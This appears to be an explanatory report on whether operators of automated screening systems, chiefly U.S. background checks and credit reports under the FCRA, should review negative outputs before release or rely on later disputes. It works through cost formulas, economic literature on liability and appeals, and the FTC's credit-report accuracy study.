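# Checking automated decisions before release or correcting them afterwards when few cause harm

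## The two kinds of control and the case for correcting errors later

Employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and public agencies use automated systems to check things such as whether an applicant has a criminal record, a borrower has missed payments or a benefit claim looks irregular. A single system can produce millions of results a year. Most harm nobody, because they contain nothing against the person. A few cause someone to lose a job, a home or money, and some of these are wrong.

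An operator can check for wrong results before releasing them, or release everything and correct the errors that come to light. Checking beforehand costs money for every result checked, including those that would have done no harm. The case for correcting errors later is that such checking is wasteful, so the operator does better to wait for complaints. Whether this argument holds depends on facts that differ between systems. The main test case is consumer reporting in the United States, the trade in credit reports and background checks. A federal law of 1970, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), regulates both kinds of control in that trade.

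### Terms

An *output* is a report, match, score, flag or decision about one person that an automated system releases. A *negative output* is one that could count against the person, such as a background report that includes a criminal record. The operator can recognise a negative output before releasing it, without knowing whether it is correct. A negative output can be correct, as when a report accurately lists a conviction, and an output can be wrong in the person's favour, as when a report misses one.

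*Adverse action* is a refusal, penalty, loss or worse terms that someone imposes on the person because of the output. The U.S. Code uses the same term for consumer reports and defines it broadly to include the denial of a job, a higher insurance charge, and any other action against the interests of a consumer who applied for something. A negative output does not always lead to adverse action, since an employer may read about an old conviction and hire the applicant anyway.

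*Ex ante review* is a check by a person or a second process before anyone releases an output or acts on it. Full review covers every output. Targeted review covers only negative outputs, either all or some of them. An operator can also review a random sample to estimate how often the system errs, but this stops only the errors in the sample.

*Ex post correction* is the repair of an error after release. The person affected can start it by disputing a record or appealing a decision. An auditor can also start it by reviewing past outputs without waiting for a complaint, as can a court or regulator by making the operator pay. The prospect of liability also gives operators a reason to prevent errors.

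*Pre-action notice* lies between the two. The output has already left the system, but the employer or agency that received it must tell the person before acting on it, so a successful objection prevents the harm. As in a dispute, the person has to find the error.

### The path of one background check

A *consumer reporting agency* is a company that compiles reports on people for lenders, employers, landlords or insurers. Credit bureaus are the largest, but firms that run background checks also count. In *Written Testimony of Ariel Nelson*, Nelson (2022), an attorney at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a nonprofit that works on behalf of low-income consumers, describes how Tyrone Henderson lost a job because of an error in a background check. His case includes most of the points at which someone could have stopped the error.

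An employer had made Henderson a conditional offer and ordered a background check from an agency called Verifications, Inc. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* (section 1681b), an employer must first tell the applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and must get written permission. The employer then sends the agency identifying details, such as name, date of birth and social security number, according to *Market Snapshot* (2019), an industry study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Errors can already be prevented at this step, because each additional identifier rules out more strangers with a similar name. In a 2015 case, the CFPB found that one large screening firm did not require employers to supply middle names.

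Verifications searched the Multistate Database, a private collection of criminal records. CoreLogic SafeRent owned the database, and a sister company sold access to it. SafeRent bought most of its records in bulk from government sources and a tenth of them from another vendor, so a court's record could pass through several firms before it reached an employer. Each firm could have added missing details or removed outdated entries. The CFPB counts more than 13,000 state courts of record, which keep and publish their files in different ways. Some remove dates of birth or parts of Social Security numbers to protect privacy, which makes it harder to tell two people apart. A 2016 survey that the CFPB cites found that state databases held a final outcome for an average of 68 percent of arrests, so a later dismissal may be missing for the rest.

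Credit reports start with data from a *furnisher*, a lender or other body that supplies information on its own customers. The Federal Trade Commission's 2020 report to Congress, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Efforts to Promote Consumer Report Accuracy and Disputes*, lists furnishers' duties, which are to have written policies on accuracy, report accurately, and investigate when a consumer disputes an item.

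To match records to Henderson, Verifications searched by date of birth, surname and only the first three letters of the first name. The search returned several felony convictions of at least one other person with Henderson's name and date of birth. Attaching a record to the wrong person in this way is called a *false match*. The FCRA's central duty applies here. Section 1681e(b) of the U.S. Code, *Compliance procedures*, requires an agency that prepares a report to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", and courts have had to work out which procedures are reasonable. FTC guidance for employment screening companies gives some warning signs: a report that lists convictions of someone with a different middle name or date of birth, several entries for one offence, or records that a court has expunged or sealed.

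An agency can compare a match with the original court file before releasing a report. The contract for the Multistate Database required customers to verify what they found. The report on Henderson was still released with another person's convictions in it, and the employer withdrew the job offer.

Agencies differ a good deal at this step. About 200 belong to a group called Concerned CRAs and self-certify that they verify database results before reporting them. According to court documents cited by Nelson, a team at First Advantage, one of the largest screening firms, looks at the hits from the automated search and reports a record if two identifiers match. The software accepts some nicknames as first names. This review is targeted but thin, and the company makes the more expensive comparison with the underlying court record only if the applicant disputes the report.

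The law adds a second duty for public records used in hiring. Section 1681k of the U.S. Code, *Public record information for employment purposes*, covers items such as arrests and convictions that are likely to hurt an applicant's chances. The agency can either keep "strict procedures" to make sure that such items are complete and up to date, which is a form of ex ante review, or replace review with a warning by notifying the applicant, when it sends the report, that it is reporting public records and to whom.

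A nearby provision, section 1681l, comes closer to a simple rule of targeted review. It covers reports based on interviews with neighbours, friends or associates. An agency may not repeat adverse information from such a report in a later one unless it has verified the information again or received it within the previous three months. Public records are exempt, and favourable information needs no second check.

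Once the report is released, the employer can still catch the error by reading it, but reports often contain little detail. Many screening products deliver only a verdict such as "eligible" or "ineligible". In a housing case Nelson describes, the manager of an apartment complex saw a name, a date of birth and a jurisdiction code, but nothing about the alleged offence. The applicant is better placed to object. Before an employer takes adverse action based even partly on a report, the FCRA's pre-action notice rule, section 1681b(b)(3), requires it to give the applicant a copy of the report and a description of the applicant's rights.

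The Act does not specify how long the employer must then wait. The CFPB quotes the FTC's position that "some reasonable period" must pass, and mentions one company that allows seven days. The notice requirement has exceptions. For certain transport jobs, if the employer and applicant have dealt only by mail, telephone or computer, the employer may reject the applicant first and send notice within three business days. Federal agencies can also withhold the notice in some national security investigations.

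Tenants and borrowers get no pre-action notice under the Act because section 1681b(b)(3) covers only reports used for employment purposes. A landlord or lender who refuses someone because of a report must give notice of that adverse action under section 1681m(a). The notice must name the agency and state the person's rights to get a free copy of the report within 60 days and to dispute it. Employers must also send this notice, after the pre-action notice. The NCLC has asked Congress to extend the employment protections to housing.

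Disputes are the main way to correct errors afterwards, and the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, section 1681i, regulates them. The agency must investigate free of charge within 30 days, with up to 15 more if the consumer sends further relevant information in that time. Within five business days, it must pass the dispute on to the furnisher that supplied the item. If the item turns out to be wrong or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the agency must correct or delete it. It may not put a deleted item back unless the furnisher certifies that the item is complete and accurate. The agency can drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, for example because the consumer sent too little information to investigate.

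The agency has to tell an employer who saw the original report about a correction only if the consumer asks. It must then notify any recipient the consumer names who got the report within the past two years for employment purposes, or within the past six months for any other purpose.

Regulators and courts provide recourse beyond the dispute process. The FTC reported in 2020 that it had brought more than 30 FCRA cases in a decade, about half of them over accuracy or the handling of disputes. In one, the tenant-screening company RealPage paid $3 million in civil penalties after the FTC alleged that it had linked some renters to other people's criminal records. Consumers can also sue. The National Consumer Law Center's *Fertile Ground for FCRA Claims*, a guide for lawyers, lists the remedies as actual damages, statutory damages, punitive damages for wilful violations, and attorney fees.

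### Why so much weight falls on the dispute

Volume is a large part of the reason. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) counts over 50 million checks a year at three firms, First Advantage, Sterling and HireRight, and another 12 million, or about 23 a minute, at Checkr, which screens workers for companies such as Uber. Some 2,000 smaller companies add to the total. The NCLC infers from the volume, and from what lawsuits have revealed about particular firms, that reports often get "very little, if any, human review", but nobody has measured this across the industry.

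The industry has grown more concentrated since those counts. First Advantage has acquired Sterling, according to a page on which Checkr compares itself with its rivals. First Advantage now advertises more than 200 million screens a year, but this figure counts screens rather than whole checks, so it cannot be compared with the NCLC's. It also advertises that 90 percent of its criminal screens in the United States close within a day. Sending someone to a courthouse to review every report would remove much of the speed that customers pay for and raise the price. The CFPB found that checks with a criminal history search were priced from under $10 to $100 or more, and that some companies charged more when a person searched the court records by hand.

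### The argument in six premises

The background screening industry has itself made parts of the argument for later correction. In *Statement of the Professional Background Screening Association*, Sorenson (2021) told a congressional subcommittee on behalf of the industry's trade association that the law protects applicants well because they see the report before the employer decides, can dispute any part of it, and are entitled to a free reinvestigation by the agency. When an applicant sued First Advantage over false matches, the company argued that its procedures met the Act's standard because it matched criminal records to the right people 99.62 percent of the time. The court rejected this as a legal defence, but it is still natural to reason that errors are rare and the people they affect have a remedy.

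Written out in full, the argument needs six premises.

1. Few outputs lead to adverse action. Most reports contain nothing negative, and some people with negative reports get the job or the flat anyway.
2. Few of the outputs that lead to adverse action are wrong. Most refusals rest on records that do belong to the applicant.
3. People notice the errors that hurt them and report them. An applicant knows without any research whether she has a felony conviction, while a reviewer would have to order a court file to find out. The loss of a job also gives her a strong reason to speak up.
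4. The operator fixes the errors that people report. In consumer reporting the law demands it, and an agency that cannot verify an item has to delete it.
5. The fix undoes the harm. Once the record is right, the person gets the job, the loan or the money, or something as good.
6. Reviewing every output costs more than it saves.

The conclusion is that the operator should release its outputs without review and put its effort into handling complaints.

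An invented example shows the argument's appeal. Suppose a system releases 10 million outputs a year, 2 percent of them lead to adverse action, and 2 percent of those adverse actions rest on an error. That makes 4,000 wrongful refusals. At $5 a review, checking every output costs $50 million, or $12,500 for each wrongful refusal, even if the reviewers catch every one. If complaints would have fully corrected half of them anyway, the cost rises to $25,000 for each of the rest. *When a check before release is worth its cost* replaces these figures with a general formula, which gives premise 6 its exact meaning.

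Premises 1 and 2 are claims about frequency, so they depend on which outputs one counts: all outputs, negative outputs, or outputs about people with common names. The section *How often outputs are wrong, and which outputs to count* tests both. Premises 3 and 4 belong together, because an error that nobody reports stays in place however well the operator handles complaints. They determine the *correction chance*, the probability that someone notices a released error, contests it and gets it fixed. *How many errors are found and fixed afterwards* examines what evidence there is on this probability. Premise 5 concerns the *recoverable share*, the part of the harm that a later correction undoes. *Whether a later correction undoes the harm* covers this premise.

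Premise 6 also depends on how good the review is. The reviewers in the example were assumed to miss nothing, and *How many errors a review before release catches* covers the real *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a review detects. The argument also depends on the operator being free to choose between the two kinds of control. *What the law requires before release and afterwards* describes how far the courts have left that choice open for consumer reports.

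Premise 6 is about reviewing every output. An operator that can recognise negative outputs in advance could review only those, at a fraction of the cost. *Checking only the outputs that can hurt someone* explains what such a check can do. The final section, *When later correction is enough and when it is not*, sorts systems by which of the six premises hold for them.

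## When a check before release is worth its cost

Reviewing 10 million outputs at $5 each cost $12,500 for every wrongful refusal that a perfect reviewer could prevent, since only 1 output in 2,500 led to one. Whether the review is worth that much depends on what a wrongful refusal costs. The review is worth paying for if each refusal costs $40,000 in lost wages, but not if it costs $500. This comparison should count only the harm that a later complaint would not have undone.

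### Deriving the rule

The comparison uses nine quantities. The table gives each one a letter and two invented values, one for a background check that causes an applicant to lose a job and one for a toll bill sent to the wrong driver.

| Symbol | Meaning | Hiring | Toll bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | share of outputs that are negative | 5% | 5% |
| a | share of negative outputs that lead to adverse action | 40% | 40% |
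| e | share of negative outputs that are wrong | 5% | 5% |
| s | catch rate of the review | 60% | 60% |
| c | cost of one review | $5 | $5 |
| H | harm of one wrong adverse action | $3,000 | $60 |
| d | correction chance | 30% | 90% |
| u | recoverable share of the harm | 50% | 100% |
| K | cost of one correction | $50 | $50 |

Start with a single wrong adverse action when the operator relies on correction alone. It does harm H. With probability d, a correction follows, which recovers u·H of the harm and costs K, counting the work of everyone involved. The average loss per wrong adverse action, L, is therefore

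L = H − d·u·H + d·K = H(1 − d·u) + d·K.

The same expression can be written as H − d(u·H − K), so a correction lowers the total loss only if it recovers more than it costs. A $50 investigation that recovers $30 raises the total loss by $20, although the wronged person may still be right to ask for it.

N outputs lead to q·a·e·N wrong adverse actions, where q is the share of outputs that are negative, a is the share of negative outputs that recipients act on, and e is the share of negative outputs that are wrong. This assumes that recipients act on wrong negative outputs as often as on correct ones.

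A review with catch rate s stops q·a·e·s·N of them. Each one it stops saves L, which is usually less than H because some of the harm would have come back later through a dispute. Reviewing everything costs c·N, so full review pays if

c < q·a·e·s·L.

Targeted review looks only at the q·N negative outputs and costs c·q·N. It stops just as many wrong adverse actions, because an output with nothing against the person in it cannot lead to one. It pays if c·q·N is less than q·a·e·s·L·N. Both sides contain q·N, and dividing it out leaves

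c < a·e·s·L.

So the share of outputs that are negative affects only the total cost of targeted review, not whether it is worthwhile. This matters for premise 1, that few outputs lead to adverse action, because either a low q or a low a can make it true. A low q counts heavily against full review but not against targeted review, while a low a or a low e counts against both.

### Two worked cases

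Using the hiring values, suppose a screening company releases a million reports. About 50,000 are negative, employers reject 20,000 applicants because of them, and 1,000 of those rejections result from errors. Each wrong rejection costs L = $3,000 × (1 − 0.15) + 0.3 × $50 = $2,565, so the total loss with correction alone is about $2.57 million.

A review that catches 60 percent of the errors prevents 600 wrong rejections and saves $1.54 million. Reviewing every output would cost $5 million, more than three times what it saves. Reviewing only the negative outputs costs $250,000 and saves the same $1.54 million, because the other reports could not have hurt the applicant. Each review is worth an average of $1.54 if the company checks every output and $30.78 if it checks only the negative ones.

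Targeted review is worth its cost by a wide margin. At $5 a review, it still pays if only 0.8 percent of negative outputs are wrong, or if reviewers catch only one error in ten. At the original error and catch rates, the company could spend up to $30 reviewing each negative report, enough for more than a quick look. If the correction chance and the recoverable share both rise to 90 percent, L falls to $615, but targeted review is still worth $7.38 per negative output. Correction alone is better only when it undoes about 88 percent of all the harm from wrong rejections, including harm to people who never complain.

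In the toll example, an error costs a driver $60. Nine in ten wrongly billed drivers contest the charge and get it all back, so L is $60 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.9 × $50 = $51. Of that, $6 is unrepaired harm and $45 is the cost of handling complaints. Targeted review is worth $0.61 per negative output, far below its $5 cost, so correction alone is the better choice. But if a second piece of software could compare number plates for ten cents with the same catch rate, it would be worth running on every bill.

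The two cases have the same q, a and e, so harmful outputs and errors are equally rare in both. The answers differ because of H, d and u. The values here are invented. The next four sections cover what researchers have measured for e, d, u and s.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The rule assumes that recipients act on wrong outputs as often as on correct ones, but they might act on wrong ones less often. An employer who notices that the middle name on a conviction differs from the applicant's may disregard the conviction, and a pre-action notice gives the applicant a chance to point out the difference in time. The formula should use the share of *wrong* negative outputs that lead to adverse action. If that share is lower than a, review is worth less. In the hiring case, it would have to drop from 40 percent to 6.5 percent before a $5 targeted review stopped being worth its cost.

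The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A false match can attach several felonies to someone with no record, and an employer may find those harder to overlook than another applicant's single old conviction, accurately reported. An employer who receives only the word "ineligible" sees no details that could suggest a mistake.

Reviewers in the rule never raise false alarms, meaning that they never remove a negative item that was correct. Real reviewers will sometimes do so, and the employer then hires someone it would have refused, or an agency pays a benefit to someone who does not qualify. Let f be the share of correct negative outputs that reviewers wrongly remove, and B the cost of each removal that changes the recipient's decision. Targeted review then pays only if

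c < a·e·s·L − a·(1 − e)·f·B.

Correct negative outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 in the hiring case, so even a small f can matter. If wrongly clearing an applicant does $3,000 of damage, the same as wrongly rejecting one, targeted review stops being worth its cost once reviewers remove about 2.3 percent of correct records. False alarms therefore favour correction alone, especially where errors are rare. Delay does too, and is easiest to count in c, as a cost to everyone whose output waits for a reviewer.

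The rule counts K only for corrections of real errors, but people with accurate records also file disputes. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that about three-quarters of appeals in United States courts fail, and notes that appellants do not pay the costs they impose on the other party and the court. If one in ten of the 19,000 correctly rejected applicants filed a dispute, handling those disputes would cost $95,000, more than six times the $15,000 spent correcting the 300 errors.

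Most of that $95,000 doesn't count in favor of review, because accurate records still go out and people can still contest them whether or not the company reviews anything. Review saves money here only if it makes groundless disputes rarer or quicker to answer. A company that already has the court file from its own review can use it to answer a dispute. If that halved the handling cost, targeted review would be worth another $0.95 per negative output, which slightly strengthens the case for it. The file would also let the company keep some accurate items that it would otherwise delete because it couldn't verify them.

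The rule also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch errors that people would have got corrected later and errors that would have gone uncorrected. In practice, a glaring error may be obvious to both the reviewer and the applicant. If the 600 errors that reviewers catch include all 300 that disputes would have fixed, targeted review saves $1.37 million instead of $1.54 million. If they include none of those 300, it saves $1.8 million. Both amounts are well above the review's $250,000 cost.

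Lastly, the rule doesn't count the benefit of finding errors in clean reports. Some clean reports are wrong because the search missed a conviction. An employer may want to know about that conviction, but a reviewer who checks only negative reports won't find it. Full review makes sense where such omissions cost, on average, more than the $5 it takes to check a clean report. Showing this requires separate evidence of harm to the report's recipient or the public.

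### All, none or the doubtful ones

Manufacturers worked out a similar rule for incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes the "all-or-none rule" from statistician W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. Let p be the average fraction of defective parts, k1 the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad part. Skipping inspection costs p·k2 per part on average, so the factory should inspect every part if k1 is below p·k2 and none otherwise. Inspecting a random half of the parts costs half as much and saves half as much, so it is never cheaper than the better of inspecting all or none.

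Deming's rule makes four assumptions: the analysis concerns one kind of part, the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, the product fails that test if and only if the part was defective, and spare parts are available. Under these assumptions, no defective part reaches a customer. In this report's terms, every error is detected and every correction undoes all of the harm, so d and u both equal 1 and L equals K. If every negative output also leads to adverse action and reviewers miss no errors, targeted review is worthwhile when c < e·K, which is the same condition as Deming's rule.

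The factory can safely skip inspection because it runs a final test of its own. A screening company that releases reports without review leaves employers and applicants to find the errors, and some people have already lost a job because of an error by the time anyone finds it.

The "all or none" rule applies to parts that are equally likely to be defective. An operator that can sort outputs by risk can apply the rule to each group separately, inspecting all of one group and none of another. Targeted review does this with two groups, negative outputs and the rest. The groups can be as small as a single output, and the problem is then one that C. K. Chow studied in the early days of machine reading.

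Printed characters are sometimes so worn or smudged that a reading machine is likely to get them wrong. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a cost to each consequence of the machine's decisions and chooses the design with the lowest expected cost, or fixes how often the machine may decline to answer and minimises errors within that limit. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for declining, now called the reject option, and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. If a correct answer costs nothing, the machine should reject a character whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. *Learning with Rejection*, a later paper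 on training classifiers with a reject option, gives examples in which a rejection means an extra medical test or passing a telephone call to a human representative.

For automated decisions about people, the equivalent of a rejection is sending the output to a reviewer. The break-even rule then gives a threshold for each negative output: review it if the probability that it is wrong exceeds

c / (a·s·L).

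In the hiring case, the threshold is about 0.8 percent. If a company could identify a half of its negative reports with an error rate of, say, 0.5 percent, it could safely release those without review and check the rest. In the toll case, the threshold is about 41 percent. Correction alone is the better policy for toll bills on average, but it might still be worth having a person check a bill based on a barely legible number plate.

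Two difficulties carry over from the research on classifiers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) points out that Chow's cost-based approach requires someone to state the cost of leaving a case undecided. The paper also examines a model that avoids this by guaranteeing a limit on the risk in the cases the classifier does decide. Screening companies may find such a limit easier to defend than a price on a lost home, but someone still has to choose the limit.

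The approach also needs reliable probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, a name-matching program might be overconfident about people with common surnames. A single threshold would then send too few of their reports to review, and a lower threshold for common names would partly correct this.

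### Who bears the loss

The calculation so far adds up everyone's costs, but the screening company pays for reviews, while a wrongly rejected applicant loses the job. A company that counted only its own expenses would save $15 for each wrong rejection it prevented, which is the average cost of handling the resulting disputes. Targeted review would then be worth 18 cents per negative report to the company, compared with $30.78 to everyone. For a $5 review to be worthwhile for the company, it would have to expect each wrong rejection to cost it about $400 more in damages, legal fees or lost customers. If only one wronged applicant in a hundred sues and wins, each successful suit would have to cost the company about $40,000.

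Economists have studied this gap as a choice between liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it, and regulation, which sets requirements beforehand. This differs slightly from the choice between correction and review, since a company may well start reviewing its outputs for fear of being sued. But it helps explain when an operator, left to itself, will choose the check that the break-even rule favours.

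Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation is preferable. One is who knows more about the risk. A screening company knows its matching software better than a regulator does, which favours liability, under which the company chooses its own checks. Another is whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm. A large credit bureau probably could, but a small screening firm might go bankrupt after a single class action, and a firm that expects the worst case to bankrupt it has less reason to prevent that outcome.

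The next condition is the chance that nobody sues. In an example from Shavell (2003), *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, an accident costs the victim $1,000, and a $10 precaution would cut its probability from 10 percent to 1 percent. Suing costs the victim $3,000, and defending the suit costs the injurer $2,000. No victim will spend $3,000 to recover $1,000, so the injurer has no reason to take the precaution, and the expected loss stays at $100. If victims did sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the expected total cost would fall to $70, including the precaution and both sides' legal costs.

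Suing would often cost wrongly rejected applicants more than the rejection did. Shavell estimates that just starting a suit might take 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour, or $5,000, which exceeds the $3,000 harm in the hiring case. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows awards of attorney fees and statutory damages, which narrow this gap for people who know they have a claim but don't help applicants who never learn why the employer lost interest.

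The argument for later correction rests on the remaining condition, administrative cost, because lawsuits arise only after something has gone wrong. How much this cost matters depends on how many outputs a compulsory check has to cover.

Shavell concluded in 1984 that liability suits the typical private injury, while activities that threaten health or the environment on a large scale call for direct regulation. Automated screening does not fit neatly into either group. Each error injures one identifiable person, as in an ordinary lawsuit, but the injuries are numerous, often modest and hard for the victim to trace. In a formal model he published the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), using both is generally better than using only one, because regulators lack perfect information and the threat of liability is too weak when injurers may escape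 suit or be unable to pay.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion by studying a different problem, uncertainty. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took too little care, but it may not know beforehand how much care a court will demand. A screening company required to follow "reasonable procedures" is in much the same position. It may check too little because it hopes a court will be lenient, or spend more than is worthwhile to be safe. Kolstad and colleagues argue that this uncertainty makes liability alone inefficient and that a safety standard set in advance can correct the problem. Because liability still gives injurers a reason to take care, the standard should be lower than it would be without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, described this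 result as a conjecture and completed the argument for it.

The equivalent of such a standard in screening would be a modest compulsory check, perhaps matching on two identifiers, and applicants it failed to protect could still sue. The case for combining a required check with liability is stronger when money cannot fully compensate the victim. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, studied accidents that kill or seriously injure people who could have reduced their own exposure to the risk. They found that negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation is partial, and that the best policy may combine it with regulation. The recoverable share is also below 1 for a lost home, though that is a lesser harm than death.

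### When the people who are wronged identify themselves

The economics of appeals provides the best theoretical case for later correction. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asked why a legal system should pay for appeals courts when it could spend the money on better trials. He answered that the losing party often knows whether the trial court made a mistake. If only people who suffered a mistake appeal, the higher court reviews just a few cases, the ones with mistakes, whereas better trials cost more in every case.

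In Shavell's 2003 book chapter, an error does $500,000 of harm, an appeal costs all parties together $150,000, and the appeals court reverses 80 percent of the errors that reach it. With appeals, the expected loss from an error is $150,000 plus 20 percent of $500,000, or $250,000, which is half the loss without them. This $250,000 corresponds to L. Shavell also concludes, as the break-even rule implies, that it is efficient to spend less on preventing errors at the start because a later stage will correct some of them.

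How much later correction reduces the value of a check before release depends on how well the correction works. In the hiring case, correction lowers the loss from $3,000 to $2,565, a cut of less than 15 percent, so the most a targeted review could be worth falls only from $36 to $30.78 per negative output. Shavell's appeals work better because every victim of an error appeals and a reversal removes all the harm.

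Victims of error will appeal, and other losing parties won't, only if the cost of appealing is in the right range. Suppose a reversal is worth $100,000 to the losing party, and the appeals court reverses 80 percent of wrong decisions and 30 percent of correct ones. An appeal is then worth $80,000 on average to a victim of error and $30,000 to any other losing party. If appealing costs $50,000, only the victims appeal. If it costs $10,000, everyone appeals, but the state can raise the cost to $50,000 with a $40,000 fee. If it costs $100,000, nobody appeals, but the state can lower the cost to $50,000 with a $50,000 subsidy. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) states the general condition that the cost to the appellant, after any fee or subsidy, must be between what an appeal is worth after a correct decision and what it is worth after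 a wrong one.

Consumer disputes easily fall outside that range. They are free and mainly take time. Suppose someone with an accurately reported conviction has a 5 percent chance of getting it deleted by mistake, and a $3,000 job is at stake. Disputing it gains them $150 on average, probably more than an hour of paperwork is worth. A fee would discourage such disputes, but it would also discourage wronged applicants who have just lost a job and cannot spare the money.

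A cheap first look can also keep down the cost of weak cases. In a 2010 article, Shavell proposed letting appellants choose a preliminary review instead of a full appeal. In his example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The preliminary review sorts cases into those with a 10 percent chance of reversal and those with a 90 percent chance. A case that starts with a 25 percent chance is not worth a full appeal, because its expected value is only $62,500, but it is worth a preliminary review. Just under 19 percent of such cases prove strong, and fully appealing only those yields an average of about $23,400 per case reviewed, after the cost of the full appeals, which exceeds the $20,000 spent on the review. A screening company could similarly compare middle names and dates of birth in a dispute before it pays for a court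 file.

Self-selection also fails when people cannot tell whether an error occurred, as Shavell acknowledges. Premise 3 is plausible for a felony conviction, but an applicant is much less likely to know whether a credit score or a fraud flag is right. Some people will then accept wrong outputs and others will contest correct ones, so complaints become a poor guide to where the errors are.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that if only victims of error appeal, a rational judge should realise this and reverse every decision that is appealed. Once that becomes known, people with correct decisions against them will appeal too, and appeals will no longer separate wrong decisions from correct ones. Shavell had already argued that rules of procedure should forbid judges to draw this inference, and the 1996 reply adds that a judge who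 cited the appeal itself as a reason for reversing would be acting improperly. Schwartz thinks such a rule would not solve the problem, because a judge who has the information has no incentive to ignore it.

Courts may be able to live with this problem, since tradition and published opinions keep judges to the trial record. A company that handles disputes in bulk has fewer such restraints. If it deletes whatever people contest because deletion is cheaper than investigation, it attracts groundless disputes. If it learns that most disputes are groundless and starts to reject them by default, wronged people lose their remedy. In both cases, complaints no longer help identify the wrong decisions, which is what made later correction cheap.

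In theory, a right of appeal can also prevent errors. Shavell (2006) argued in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of an appeal leads judges to decide better in the first place, so few appeals need to take place. For a screening company, the equivalent threat is the cost of a dispute, which averages $15 for each wrong rejection and gives the company little reason to change its matching software.

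Even where self-selection works perfectly, the appeals argument compares later correction with spending more on *every* first decision. That is a natural alternative for trials, but for automated outputs it means full review, which the break-even rule also tends to reject. A company that can recognise negative outputs can improve its first decisions by reviewing only those, which make up one report in twenty in the hiring case. Reviewing all 50,000 negative reports costs $250,000, while handling the 300 successful disputes costs $15,000. But disputes alone leave about $2.55 million of harm, and adding the review reduces that to about $1 million, with disputes still available for the errors it misses.

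## How often outputs are wrong, and which outputs to count

The break-even rule for targeted review depends on e, the share of negative outputs that are wrong. Published error rates seldom measure e. They are usually the number of errors divided by all outputs, all people or all complaints, and the choice of denominator changes the rate a great deal.

First Advantage argued in court that it matched records to the right people 99.62 percent of the time. If this means that 0.38 percent of all its reports contain a false match, and 5 percent of reports are negative, as in the hiring case, then 7.6 percent of the negative reports are wrong and reviewing each one is worth $46.79. If it means instead that 0.38 percent of the reports with a criminal record are wrong, each review is worth only $2.34, less than the $5 it costs.

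### How the FTC measured errors in credit reports

In 2003 Congress ordered the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports. The main results are in the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). Some earlier surveys relied on consumers' own reports of mistakes, without checking them. Others counted only successful disputes by people who had been refused credit. The FTC had consumers identify possible errors and then used the ordinary dispute process to test them.

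The three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, drew 200,100 people at random from their files. The FTC sent invitations to 28,549 of them, and 1,001 gave usable interviews, a response rate of 3.9 percent not counting undeliverable letters. Two pilot studies had shown that people with low credit scores were less likely to take part and more likely to find errors. The FTC therefore sent proportionally more invitations to people with below-average scores and offered them $75 instead of $25. The participants' scores were close to the national distribution.

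Each participant went through the reports from all three bureaus by telephone with a study associate, who explained the entries and helped look for mistakes. In total, participants reviewed 2,968 reports. An alleged error was "potentially material" if it concerned information that credit scores use, such as a late payment, a debt in collection or an account that belonged to someone else, but not if it was only a misspelled address. The associate prepared a dispute letter for each affected report, and the participant signed it and posted it to the bureau. The letter did not reveal that the sender was taking part in a study.

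At least eight weeks later, the associates obtained new copies of the disputed reports and looked for changes. The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which develops the credit scores that most lenders use, had kept a frozen copy of each original report. Its analysts applied only the corrections to that copy and recalculated the score, so new loans or payments in the meantime could not affect the comparison.

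Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26 percent) disputed at least one potentially material error. The bureaus changed the credit reports of 206 of them, or 21 percent of all participants. The changes altered the credit scores of 129 people, mostly upwards. For 52 people, or 5.2 percent of participants, scores rose enough to move them into a better risk tier for car loans. In May 2012, the interest rate on a five-year car loan ranged from about 3.7 percent in the best tier to 17.3 percent in the worst. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that one participant in 20 had an error that probably made credit more expensive.

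### One set of errors, several rates

The corrections that moved people to a better tier can produce at least four different rates.

| Counted among | Moved to a better tier | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 65 of 2,968 | 2.2% | The chance that one report, picked at random, has an error this serious |
| All participants | 52 of 1,001 | 5.2% | The chance that a person has one in at least one of three reports |
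| Participants who disputed | 52 of 262 | 20% | The chance that a person who disputes something ends up in a better tier |
| Participants with a correction | 52 of 206 | 25% | The chance that a person who gets a correction ends up in a better tier |

The credit reporting industry prefers the first row. Its trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), announced the study under the headline *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate* (2013) and said that 2.2 percent of reports had an error that would raise the price of credit. *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, a set of slides in the Utah legislature's files, describes the other 97.8 percent as "materially accurate".

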